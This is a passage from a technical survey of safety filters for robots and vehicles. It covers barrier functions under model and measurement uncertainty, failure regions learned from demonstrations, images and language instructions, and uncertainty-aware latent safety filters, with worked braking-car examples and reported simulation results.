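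The derivation fails because it assumes that the filter can always find an action that satisfies the barrier condition under the model. When h is negative, the condition requires h to rise, but full braking only keeps h constant, even on a dry road. Increasing α requires h to rise faster, which braking cannot achieve.

Adding a robust term to the condition does not solve the problem either. At the edge of the old safe set, h decreases in the worst case even under full braking, so no action meets the stricter condition. The designer has to replace h with a function that allows for the weaker brakes, such as d − v²/10, which brings back the 40 m intervention point. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* likewise guarantees the existence of its robust barrier functions only when the action has no limits.

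### Backup barrier functions

For more complicated machines, a designer may not be able to write down an h that respects the action limits. A *backup barrier function* constructs one while the system runs. Like the switching filter with a backup controller, it predicts the path under the backup and requires that path to end at a safe point. But it applies barrier conditions along the path instead of accepting or rejecting the proposed action. Because the backup controller respects the action limits, a permitted action always exists if the model is exact.

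The prediction depends on the model, so a model error can make a dangerous path look safe. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, using a simulation similar to the braking car. An object must stay on one side of a line while its main controller pushes it towards the line at full power. It can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1, and an unknown disturbance changes that rate by up to 0.08 in either direction. The standard backup filter did not account for the disturbance and let the object cross the line. An earlier robust version allowed for the worst disturbance at all times and kept the object safe, but at lower speeds than the paper's new method allowed.

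The new method estimates the disturbance by comparing the measured motion with the model's prediction. Suppose that the disturbance never exceeds δ and changes at a rate of at most r. After t seconds, the error in the estimate is at most

δe^(−λt) + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where λ controls how quickly the estimator responds. In one of their tests, the disturbance oscillates slowly and r is 0.016. With λ = 1 per second, the bound would fall from 0.08 towards 0.016. For a constant disturbance, r is zero and the bound shrinks to nothing. The formula assumes exact measurements of the state. In practice, a large λ would also amplify sensor noise.

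The filter must also allow for errors that build up along the predicted path. The paper's general formula makes this allowance grow exponentially with the length of the prediction. For a constant disturbance in the example above, an estimation error of 0.08 adds an allowance of about 0.14 to a one-second prediction and 1.53 to a three-second prediction. Position and speed together could deviate by only about 0.43 in three seconds, so the general formula gives an allowance more than three times as large as needed. Van Wijk and colleagues note that formulas tailored to a particular system can be tighter.

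They also simulated a quadrotor whose operator had lost the connection, leaving it with no commanded thrust. The filter kept it above a minimum altitude despite an unknown sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² and a varying vertical acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s². The method assumes known limits on the disturbance and its rate of change, and it needs a backup controller that works under every disturbance within those limits.

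### Estimating unknown parameters

Sometimes the designer knows the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. An *adaptive* barrier method estimates these numbers while the system moves.

Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, apply this idea to a simulated quadrotor with six uncertain quantities, including its mass, its air resistance and an unwanted turning force from its propellers. The simulated quadrotor was about 59% heavier than its model, so a given thrust accelerated it about 37% less. A backup filter that relied on the model intervened too late, and the quadrotor dropped below its minimum altitude. The adaptive filter started with a known range for each quantity, relaxed its safety margins as measurements narrowed those ranges, and kept the quadrotor within its limits.

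The margins are largest at the start, when the parameters are most uncertain. Daş and colleagues acknowledge that the set of states they can certify may then be empty, and their theorem covers only systems that start inside this set. Predicting over a shorter time or starting with narrower parameter ranges can help. If the optimisation later fails to find a permitted action, the filter can switch to the backup controller, which must be safe for every parameter value in the original ranges.

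An estimator that works separately from the filter can still be inaccurate when the system approaches the edge of the safe set. Kamaldar combines estimation and filtering. The proof adds three quantities: a term that grows without limit as h approaches zero, a measure of how far the system is from its goal, and the squared error in the parameter estimates. The rule for updating the estimates cancels the unknown error terms in the total's rate of change. This limits how fast the total can grow, so it cannot become infinite in a finite time, and h cannot reach zero.

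This argument works even if the estimates never become correct. In Kamaldar's simulation of adaptive cruise control, the car's nearly constant speed provided too little information to identify its air resistance, but the car stayed safe. The proof requires constant parameters that enter the equations linearly, a known limit on their size, and an action that always influences h directly and whose effect is known exactly. The optimisation also places no limit on the action. The slippery-road example does not meet these conditions, because the unknown grip changes the effect of the brakes and the braking force is limited.

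### Errors in the measured state

All the methods above that adjust to an unknown disturbance or parameter do so by measuring how the system moves, which requires knowing the correct state. An error in the dynamics model makes the filter wrong about where an action will take the system, while an error in the measured state can make it choose an action for the wrong situation.

If a speedometer can be wrong by up to 2 m/s, the braking filter can add 2 m/s to every reading. When the car is moving at 20 m/s and the display shows 18, the filter uses 20 and brakes in time. But when the display correctly shows 20, the filter uses 22 and starts braking at 30.25 m instead of 25 m.

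*Safety Under State Uncertainty* takes a more general approach, extending its result on action errors to measurement errors. This works because, if the controller's action varies continuously with the state, a small error in the estimated state causes only a small error in the action. The system stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and in an enlarged set when they are somewhat larger. A designer can build the filter without knowing the size of the error, but needs to know it to determine which guarantee applies.

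The paper tests the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a corridor two units wide. The main controller tracks a winding path that goes outside the corridor, and the measurement error always makes the robot appear closer to the centre than it is. An ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the safe set when the error parameter was only 0.1. At 0.25, a filter with only the squared term reduced the violation but did not prevent it, while filters with both terms and large enough constants kept the robot in the corridor. In a second simulation, of a Segway with an error parameter of 0.2, only the robust filter maintained safety.

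With strong settings (γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error parameter of 0.1), the corridor robot stayed near the centre and hardly followed its path. Very large constants can weaken the protection, because they make the controller change its action sharply in response to tiny measurement errors. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly.

Paudel and Borquez instead make the uncertainty part of the reachability problem. Their systems use estimators such as a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements to produce an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The value function depends on both. The calculation enlarges the failure region when the position is less certain. It also treats the difference between each new measurement and its predicted value as a bounded input chosen by the opponent in the game.

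A constant κ sets the size of both allowances. For a position with two coordinates, a positive value guarantees that the system is outside the real failure region with probability at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2. This guarantee applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. If a run consisted of 100 independent instants, each with a 98.9% chance of safety, the chance of staying safe throughout would be only about one in three. Real errors at neighbouring instants are related, so this is not an estimate of the actual risk.

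They tested the method on a vehicle evading a pursuer, a quadrotor flying past an obstacle in the worst possible wind, and a car moving away from the beacon that measures its position. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3. The pursuit results are ranges over three levels of starting uncertainty, with 7,500 runs at each level. The other two tasks had 2,000 runs per filter. The fixed margin is the larger of the two they tried.

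| Task | No filter | Filter ignoring estimation error | Fixed margin | Estimation-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 25.4–31.4 | 24.3–30.4 | 4.1–7.2 | 0.1–2.5 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 70.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Car with beacon | 93.4 | 61.3 | 0 | 0 |

With κ = 2, the quadrotor collided in 1.55% of runs when using the estimation-aware filter. In the pursuit task with κ = 3, the highest failure rate was 2.5% per run. This can exceed the theorem's bound of 1.1% because the bound applies to each instant, and a run contains many instants. The value function was also only a neural network's approximation. On the part of the pursuit problem where a grid calculation was feasible, the network labelled about 4 to 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe.

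How much the estimation-aware filter restricted the system varied by task. In the pursuit task, it intervened in 91 to 100% of runs, compared with 20 to 23% for the filter that ignored estimation error. Paudel and Borquez attribute this partly to the deliberately large sensor noise. In the other two tasks, it was less restrictive than the fixed margin. The quadrotor passed the obstacle with an average clearance of 0.49 m instead of 0.79 m, and the car's filter was active 29% of the time instead of 49%. A fixed margin has to cover the greatest uncertainty everywhere, while the estimation-aware filter can use a small margin near the beacon and a larger one farther away.

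The method assumes that the failure region is known and that the dynamics are known except for a bounded disturbance. It also assumes that the estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with the spread that the estimator outputs. If the estimator understated this spread, the enlarged failure region would be too small.

### Failures that no bound covers

A bound can account for uncertainty about a failure that the designer has already described. If a wall may be up to 3 m nearer than the map shows, extending the failure region by 3 m covers every possible position of the wall. The simulations above all start from such a description: the edge of a corridor, a minimum altitude, or a circle around an obstacle.

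None of these methods can allow for a failure that nobody has specified, such as the toppling load in the earlier example. The filter that plans for weak brakes applies them fully at 40 m. On a dry road, this topples the load, even though the braking error is within its bound and the car stays well clear of the wall. A wider bound on the braking error would only make the filter brake earlier and topple the load farther from the wall.

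## Failure regions learned from demonstrations, labels and instructions

Several newer methods try to learn the failure region from safe demonstrations, labeled images, a picture of the outcome to avoid, or an instruction in words, so that people don't have to specify it with a formula.

### Why some failures have no formula

Collision is unusually easy to write down. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) represents obstacles as disks with centres o₁, o₂, … and radii ρ₁, ρ₂, …. If p(s) is the robot's position, the margin function is

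ℓ(s) = min over k of (‖p(s) − oₖ‖ − ρₖ),

which is the distance to the edge of the nearest disk. The formula needs only the robot's position and a list of disks, so it still works when the obstacles change.

Spilling has no such formula. Nakamura and colleagues used a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets. Its cameras cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag, so the state lacks the positions that determine whether they fall out. Even with those positions, someone would have to write a function that separates spilled from unspilled arrangements, and a model of how the gripper, soft bag, sweets and table interact. Breaking raises a similar problem, since whether a mug cracks depends on force and material as well as distance.

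The limit can also depend on context. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm may carry a dry sponge, but not a cup of water, over a laptop. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a homeowner wants a robot to stay off an expensive rug, which a map of the room's geometry shows as free floor.

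There is also no complete list of harms. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) mentions toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack, placing something heavy on a fragile surface and leaving a container unstable. Anyone could add more, and no test shows when the list is complete.

### Safe demonstrations

People often respect limits that they could not write down. *Inverse constraint learning* infers these limits from recordings of an expert completing tasks without failing and a reward function that describes the expert's goal. The algorithm looks for states that the expert avoided even though they would have earned more reward, and marks them as forbidden.

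*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the forbidden states are the unsafe set rather than only the failure region. In its example, a driver crosses a forest, and the failure region consists of the trees. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable, so both kinds of state are missing from the recordings.

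Their lemma shows that maximising reward while staying out of the failure region has the same solutions as maximising reward while staying out of the whole unsafe set. A controller that never fails must stay out of the unsafe set, because every path from there leads to failure, and staying out of the unsafe set is enough to prevent failure because that set contains the failure region. Safe behaviour therefore cannot show which of the two regions the expert was trying to avoid.

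The theorem describes what a learning algorithm finds. The algorithm first trains a controller with no constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this controller visits from those the expert visits. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often the learner and the expert visit state s, the best classifier gives the score

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)).

The score is infinite only in the unsafe set, where the expert's frequency is zero and the learner's is positive. Both frequencies are positive everywhere else, so the score there is finite.

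This argument requires an expert who never fails, a known reward and exact solutions to both training problems. The learner and the expert must also act randomly enough to visit every state open to them. The theorem meets this condition by including a reward for randomness. Human experts act from habit, but Qadri and colleagues note that recordings of many different tasks help, because together they cover more of the safe states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which trains a barrier function this way, warns that safe states the expert never visits can end up forbidden. For example, demonstrations from a driver who always brakes 60 m from the wall could produce a 60 m limit.

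Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars moved forwards at 0.6 unless the controller changed their speed. The controller could change the agile car's speed by up to 1.5 and the other's by only 0.7, with the same limits on their turning rates. A disturbance could push either car by up to 0.6 in each direction. If the cars face the obstacle along one of these directions, the agile one can back away at 0.3 against the worst push, while the other still moves towards the obstacle at 0.5.

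A simulated expert that knew the obstacle's location supplied about 200 drives for each car, with varied starts and goals. For comparison, the researchers computed the true unsafe sets on a grid of 8 million points. The less agile car had the larger unsafe set, and the limit learned for each car resembled that car's own unsafe set. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states the drives did not cover. The agile car's unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle, and the researchers suggest that this is why earlier work, which often used agile systems, gave the impression that the method finds the failure region.

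The distinction matters when a designer reuses a learned limit on another machine. Suppose a driver whose car can brake at 8 m/s² demonstrates how to approach the wall. The recordings include gaps as small as 25 m at 20 m/s, so the algorithm learns to forbid states with d < v²/16. If a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² uses those states as its unsafe set, its filter brakes too late, just as the dry-road filter did on the slippery road.

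The designer can avoid this by treating the learned region as a failure region and computing a new unsafe set for the weaker brakes. The filter then correctly intervenes at 40 m. Qadri and colleagues expect this kind of transfer to be overcautious when the first system is only moderately agile, but it is exact in the car example and whenever the learned region lies inside the weaker system's own unsafe set. This is because a system that can avoid failure can do so without entering its unsafe set, and therefore without entering the learned region inside it.

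In the other direction, the learned limit is permanently too cautious. Demonstrations from a driver with weak brakes produce a limit of 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and a car with strong brakes that must respect it loses 15 m of usable road. A new computation cannot recover this space, because the learned region already forbids it. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned limit forbids. With drivers whose brakes deliver 5, 8 and 10 m/s², the limit at 20 m/s would be 20 m. It would shrink to the wall itself only if one of the demonstrating cars could stop instantly.

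Some methods also need a dynamics model to learn the constraint. Constrained inverse optimal control uses conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy. For a constraint c(s, a) ≤ 0, these conditions include a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with λc = 0, so λ can be positive only where c = 0, at the edge of the permitted region. If the expert gives up reward that was available under the model, λ must be positive, which places the expert at that edge. Such methods typically assume known dynamics, according to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). Many alternatives that work without known dynamics need exploration that can violate the constraint, or recordings that may contain violations.

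Zhang and colleagues learn a local dynamics model from the safe demonstrations. They use it to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward, and treat that behaviour as evidence of what the expert was avoiding. In simulation, the method used no unsafe data and produced safer results than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. However, an error in the learned model can distort the constraint. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s² but the learned value is 8, the driver seems to brake 15 m too early, and the method may infer a restriction that does not exist.

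Demonstrations, like a mentor's answers, cannot reveal a failure that the expert does not know about, such as the toppling load. They also contain no evidence about a harm if none of the tasks gave the expert a reason to go near it. If neither the learner nor the expert visits a state, the ratio in the theorem is zero divided by zero.

### Labelled images

Someone who cannot define a spill can usually recognise one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace the hand-written margin with a classifier trained on images of safe and failed situations. The classifier works on latent states, the compressed descriptions that a world model computes from camera images. Its score ℓ(z) for a latent state z should be positive if the situation is safe and negative if it is a failure. Training minimises

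average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)},

where δ is a positive constant. A safe image adds nothing to the total once its score reaches δ, and a failure image adds nothing once its score falls to −δ. With δ = 1, a score of 0.3 costs 0.7 for a safe image and 1.3 for a failure. If δ were zero, the classifier could reach a perfect total by giving every image a score of zero. Because each group has its own average, a small number of failure images counts as much as a large number of safe ones.

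The classifier identifies only failures that have already happened. The safety Bellman equation then works backwards from those failures, using the world model as its dynamics model. In one simulated run, a robot arm pushed two blocks until they fell over. The classifier flagged the final image, at step 28, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The same computation also spreads the classifier's errors. For a car at 20 m/s, if the classifier scores a crash into the wall as safe, the unsafe set loses the wall and the 25 m in front of it. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for a wall, the unsafe set gains the 25 m in front of the shadow. A single false alarm makes a whole path count as unsafe, because the value function uses the lowest score along it. A missed failure matters less if the evidence persists. For example, spilled sweets stay on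 the table, so the classifier may still detect them in the next image.

When a classifier misses a failure, it scores that state too high. The safest action is the one that leads to the highest value, so the computation favours such states. If the classifier misses toppled blocks when the robot's arm hides them from the camera, the resulting controller may treat that arm position as a way to escape failure.

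Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images of the bag by hand and suggested that vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could do this work. Tabbara and colleagues tested the idea in August 2026 by showing eleven such models 250 failures and 250 safe situations from simulated robot tasks, each with an instruction to avoid certain objects. Any disturbance of those objects counted as a failure, including by something the robot had pushed. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 75.8%, but detected only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the failures but also labelled about 64% of the safe images as failures. Two models labelled every image safe. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models might provide rough labels for training but could not yet define the failure region of a working filter.

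Such a classifier cannot detect a failure that leaves no trace in its input, such as damage inside a closed device. It is also not trained to flag kinds of failure that its labels leave out, so one trained on spills may give a torn but still full bag a positive score. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would protect only against failures that appear in the robot's own representation of the world.

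### A failure shown as a picture

A classifier trained for one failure cannot adapt when the user's requirements change. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that lets the user specify a new failure while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of the unwanted outcome, and the filter keeps the robot away from situations that resemble it.

The world model turns the user's image into a latent state z_c. A small network P, which the researchers call a failure projector, then extracts the features that matter for the failure from both z_c and the current latent state z. The margin is

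ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ. During training, the filter practises with randomly chosen images from the world model's data as the failure to avoid.

The researchers set the threshold δ by conformal calibration. They take N held-out pairs of images that count as the same failure, sort the pairs' margins from smallest to largest, and set δ to the margin at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. With 999 pairs and α = 0.1, δ is the 900th smallest margin. A new pair of matching images from the same source as the held-out pairs then falls within the threshold with probability at least 90%.

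The user can change δ without retraining the filter. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers both terms in the minimum of the safety Bellman equation by δ, so the value function falls by δ at every state. For an exact solution, the unsafe set is therefore the states where the original value function is below δ. The calibration guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not errors in the learned value function.

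Agrawal and colleagues first tested AnySafe on a simulated car that moved at 1 m/s, using 50 different failure images. The filter wrongly classified about 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 48% without the failure projector. Its controller avoided failure in 92.4% of runs from 250 starting states where this was possible. A latent filter trained for a single fixed region succeeded in 90.8% of runs, and an adaptable filter that knew the car's true state succeeded in 98.8%. Calibration changed the size of the failure region as intended. With failure radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

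The researchers also tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. Each failure image showed the chocolates in a forbidden area. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps that brought the chocolates close to the forbidden area, then replayed the same commands with the filter active. The chocolates came within the threshold distance less than 2% of the time. Three latent filters, each trained for a different fixed area, missed a new forbidden area between two of those areas, but AnySafe detected it. Calibrating with α = 0.01 instead of 0.1 made AnySafe intervene earlier.

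AnySafe adapts only to images like those in the world model's training data. It also relies on the projector's learned measure of similarity. In the sweeping task, the researchers trained the projector on the positions of the objects, so a photograph of a crushed chocolate would give the filter the chocolate's position but would not indicate that it was crushed. The failure region excludes any failure that nobody thinks to show the filter.

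### Instructions in words

People can use language to describe failures for which they have no picture. In the system of Santos and colleagues, a user tells a ground robot what to avoid, and a vision-language model draws boxes around the matching objects in the camera image. The system uses depth measurements to project the boxes onto the floor and adds these areas to the failure region. It then updates the value function, starting from the previous one because most of it should still be correct.

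The wording of an instruction can change the size of the failure region. In a simulated home gym, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area. With "exercise station", the region was 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. In a simulated hallway, several descriptions of the same rug all produced regions of about the right area.

Of the four methods compared in these two rooms, only the filter that used the instruction avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas the user had named. It overrode the planner 24% of the time in the gym and 62% in the hallway. In a trial on a real robot, it also kept out of an area marked by caution tape and reached the goal in 26.2 seconds, compared with 17.6 seconds for a planner that drove through the area.

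An instruction can also arrive too late. In the gym, the update took about three seconds, and a command given 12 seconds into the run left too little time to avoid the mat completely. The reachability proof assumes the robot starts in the safe set, but a new instruction can put its current state in the unsafe set. The filter can then only try to move the robot out of the forbidden area as quickly as possible.

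Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, handle a wider range of instructions. A large language model, GPT-4o, converts each sentence into a template with fields for the kind of rule, the object, a distance to keep, and limits on speed and turning rate. An instruction to take care near the stairs, for example, can become

ℓ(s) = max{distance to the stairs area, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)},

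where v is speed, ω is turning rate, and v_max and ω_max are their limits. This margin is negative only if the robot is inside the area and also moving or turning too fast.

GPT-4o produced the correct template in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulations with perfect sensing, the robot obeyed every instruction about areas, objects not to go under and distances to keep, and it slowed down when told to in 93% of runs. It finished the task less reliably. With vague instructions, such as a warning that fruit can fall from trees, it always obeyed but reached the goal in only 60% of runs. Feng and colleagues note that their filter samples only a limited number of possible actions over a short time horizon, so it does not formally guarantee safety. Their template also has no field for the tilt of a cup or the force of a grip.

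Brunke and colleagues' system identifies the objects in a scene and, without needing an instruction, uses GPT-4o to identify which combinations are dangerous given what the robot is holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, the resulting rules are to keep the cup from passing above the laptop, to approach the laptop cautiously and to limit rotation. The system fits a smooth shape around the laptop and the space above it to define a barrier function. To make the approach cautious, it lowers the rate at which the barrier function may fall. The rotation rule is weaker because the filter penalises tilting but does not forbid it.

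On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones when asked for all of them at once, but only 29% of its answers were correct. When asked about each possible constraint separately, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. The other 40% would restrict the robot unnecessarily. The researchers tuned their prompts until the results on their validation data were good enough, so the figures may be lower for new scenes.

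In 40 trials with a human operating a real robot arm, the full filter allowed no violations. With a filter that accounted only for collisions, the robot was in violation up to 65% of the time, depending on the scene and the object it held. But Brunke and colleagues measured violations against the constraints that their own system had generated, so any danger GPT-4o missed would not have been counted.

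Tabbara and colleagues instead trained a single reachability filter that takes the instruction as an input. They tested it on three tasks, with 50 simulated scenes each. In two, a robot arm had to avoid named objects while moving a block or wiping a table. In the third, it had to stack three blocks in a given order. One version of the filter received the true positions of all objects, and the other used camera images. The table gives the results in per cent.

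| Result | No filter | True positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Wiping: runs with a collision | 84 | 48 | 72 |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62 | 9 | 6 |
| Stacking: runs with blocks grasped in the right order | 0 | 82 | 80 |

The robot still hit forbidden objects in nearly half of the runs when the filter was given their exact positions, so poor vision cannot explain all the failures. The learned value function was also unreliable. In a separate test with one forbidden and one permitted object, the camera-based filter allowed collisions with the forbidden object in 26% of the block-moving runs. The rate rose to 52% with objects that were not used in training.

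Instructions cover only dangers that someone mentions or a language model proposes, and only if the system can recognise the objects involved and express the rule. But they can help with a failure that the state leaves out. A passenger who knows about the load in the braking car could ask it to brake no harder than 6 m/s², and the filter could enforce this limit without a model of how the load topples. The car would then need 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so if the passenger spoke up 30 m from the wall, it could not both obey the instruction and stop in time.

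## Safety filters built on learned world models, and what can be proved about them

A *latent safety filter* learns its failure classifier, and it also learns its dynamics model from recordings of observations and actions. The reachability argument then applies to the learned model, and several recent papers examine how much of it holds for the real system.

### Building the filter

Nakamura and colleagues use a world model made of two networks. The *encoder* combines the current observation with the model's own prediction to produce a latent state z, and the *transition model* predicts the next latent state from z and the action a. Both networks can learn from recordings without access to the true state. The failure classifier ℓ(z) supplies the margin.

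The last step is reachability analysis. The latent state in one of the simulations is a list of 544 numbers, which is too many for a grid, so the method uses reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model's predictions. The program encodes a random observation from the recordings, tries actions in the model and scores the predicted states with the classifier. In that simulation, each imagined run lasts only 25 steps, because longer ones can drift away from anything in the data. The robot does not move during this training, so the imagined failures cause no damage.

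The training solves the discounted safety Bellman equation on latent states:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and E averages over the model's predictions when they are random. Discounting makes the repeated updates converge to a single solution because each update shrinks the difference between any two guesses at V. If the guesses differ by at most 1 everywhere, neither the maximum nor the minimum can increase this difference, so they differ by at most γ after one update, γ² after two, and so on. With γ = 1, the difference may not shrink.

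Discounting also limits how far ahead the filter can detect an unavoidable failure. Suppose the classifier gives every non-failure state a score of 1 and every failure state a score of −1, and a lasting failure is unavoidable in k steps. The equation then gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.98, V is positive until 34 steps before the failure, so a filter that intervenes at zero treats earlier states as safe even though failure is already unavoidable. With γ = 0.999, it intervenes 692 steps ahead.

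The average can also make a dangerous action look safe. If an action leads to a value of −1 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, its average value is 0.8, and the filter allows it. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer can use the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

Even an exact solution would assure safety only in the robot's own representation of the world, which depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

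Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how that representation can go wrong. Their world model had no training data on a car entering a forbidden region. When it predicted the result of driving there, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. The Bellman equation favours such false escapes, just as it favours states where the classifier misses a failure.

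### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds to the latent state a measure of the world model's uncertainty due to lack of data. Seo and colleagues train several additional networks on the same recordings, each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The networks' predictions should be similar where data were plentiful, but tend to differ where data were missing because the networks had no shared examples to learn from.

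The measure must separate this ignorance from ordinary randomness, such as the way a dropped ball bounces. UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is a measure of spread called Rényi entropy. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation, u is 0.12 when their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.68 when they are four apart. The highest possible value for two networks is about 0.69.

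UNISafe calculates u from the current latent state and the action. The predicted state alone would not be enough, since the imagined car that jumped to safety ended up in a perfectly familiar place. The filter then replaces the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The new margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or the networks disagree too much. Reachability analysis extends the unsafe set backwards from both, so the filter also intervenes when the robot would otherwise be unable to avoid unfamiliar territory.

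The threshold ε is set by conformal calibration, as in AnySafe, but on whole held-out runs. Each run is assigned the level of disagreement that all but a small share of its transitions stay below, and ε is set at or above that level for most runs. For a new run from the same source, the probability that disagreement stays within ε on all but that small share of transitions is at least the chosen value.

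This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but not how often the networks make the same wrong prediction, because the held-out data contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues call it a component-level assurance and say that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances.

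UNISafe offers some protection against failures that nobody specified. In the block-stacking game Jenga, a tower can fall in far more ways than the recordings show, and the filter can avoid an unrecorded collapse because the transitions leading to it differ from those in the recordings. But it would not flag the toppling load from the braking example if the recordings contained many toppled loads that nobody had labelled as failures, because the networks' predictions of the fall would be accurate and would agree with each other.

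### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) uses inconsistencies in the learned value function's estimates to adjust the threshold at which the backup controller takes over. It leaves the value function itself unchanged (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*).

Let Q(z, a) be the learned value of taking action a in latent state z and then acting as safely as possible. After the robot acts, it observes its new situation, encodes it as z_new and recalculates the value of what it has just done:

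R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z_new) }.

If Q(z, a) is larger than R, the first estimate was too optimistic. The filter records the difference as an error score, or zero if the estimate was not too optimistic. From the past scores it computes an allowance q that covers a chosen share of them. It then lets the next proposed action through only if

Q(z, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(z),

where ε is the smallest value the designer wants the next state to have. This works because R is never more than (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γV(z_new). If q is large enough to cover the error, R is at least Q(z, a) − q, and the two inequalities together give V(z_new) ≥ ε.

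The share that q leaves uncovered also adapts. Huriot and colleagues aimed for the error to exceed q in 20% of steps. With their settings, each such error lowers the uncovered share by 4 percentage points, and each step without one raises it by 1. Starting from 20%, five such errors in a row bring it to zero, and the filter then hands control to the backup.

This rule's guarantee holds even when new cases don't resemble old ones. With these settings, the proportion of errors after T steps differs from the 20% target by at most 17/T, so it can be as high as 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000. The bound applies to the average, so errors can still occur at the worst moments. A filter could even meet the target by forcing the backup on four steps out of five and relying on the value function unconditionally on the fifth.

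Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often a permitted action leads to a state whose *learned* value is below ε, and learned values can be wrong. It also does not certify the backup controller, which ACoFi treats only as the safest option available.

### Measuring the gap between prediction and observation

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal explain why both signals can miss a faulty world model. UNISafe's extra networks learned from the same recordings as the world model, so they can share its mistakes. ACoFi compares two estimates from a value function trained inside that model. These estimates can agree even when both are wrong. In one simulation with a slippery patch, neither signal responded enough to prevent a collision.

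Their filter measures the prediction error directly, as the distance between the latent state the world model predicts at each step and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It uses past distances to choose a radius q, adapting it with the same kind of rule as ACoFi. It then searches the latent states within q of the next prediction for the lowest value, instead of using only the value of the predicted state. The search repeatedly moves towards lower values and returns to the edge of this neighbourhood whenever it steps outside. If the lowest value it finds is at or below the threshold, the safety controller takes over.

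A maximum radius keeps the search out of latent states that correspond to no physical state. The researchers set this maximum from held-out runs, much as UNISafe sets ε. The filter starts with the maximum radius and becomes less restrictive as it collects accurate predictions.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the observed latent state falls outside the radius. With the settings from their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% chance that this happens in no more than 31.7% of the steps in a new 1,000-step run. With their settings for the real arm, the bound is weaker, with at least a 75% chance that it happens in no more than 46.7% of steps. The proof requires the new run to resemble the held-out runs.

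Staying inside the radius does not guarantee safety either. The search allows for an error in the next state, but the value function still evaluates what happens afterwards using the faulty model. On the slippery road, even the value at the correct gap and speed would be based on braking at 8 m/s². The method is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. While the driver holds a steady speed, the car moves as predicted on any road, so the prediction error stays small until the brakes come on.

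### Latent barrier functions

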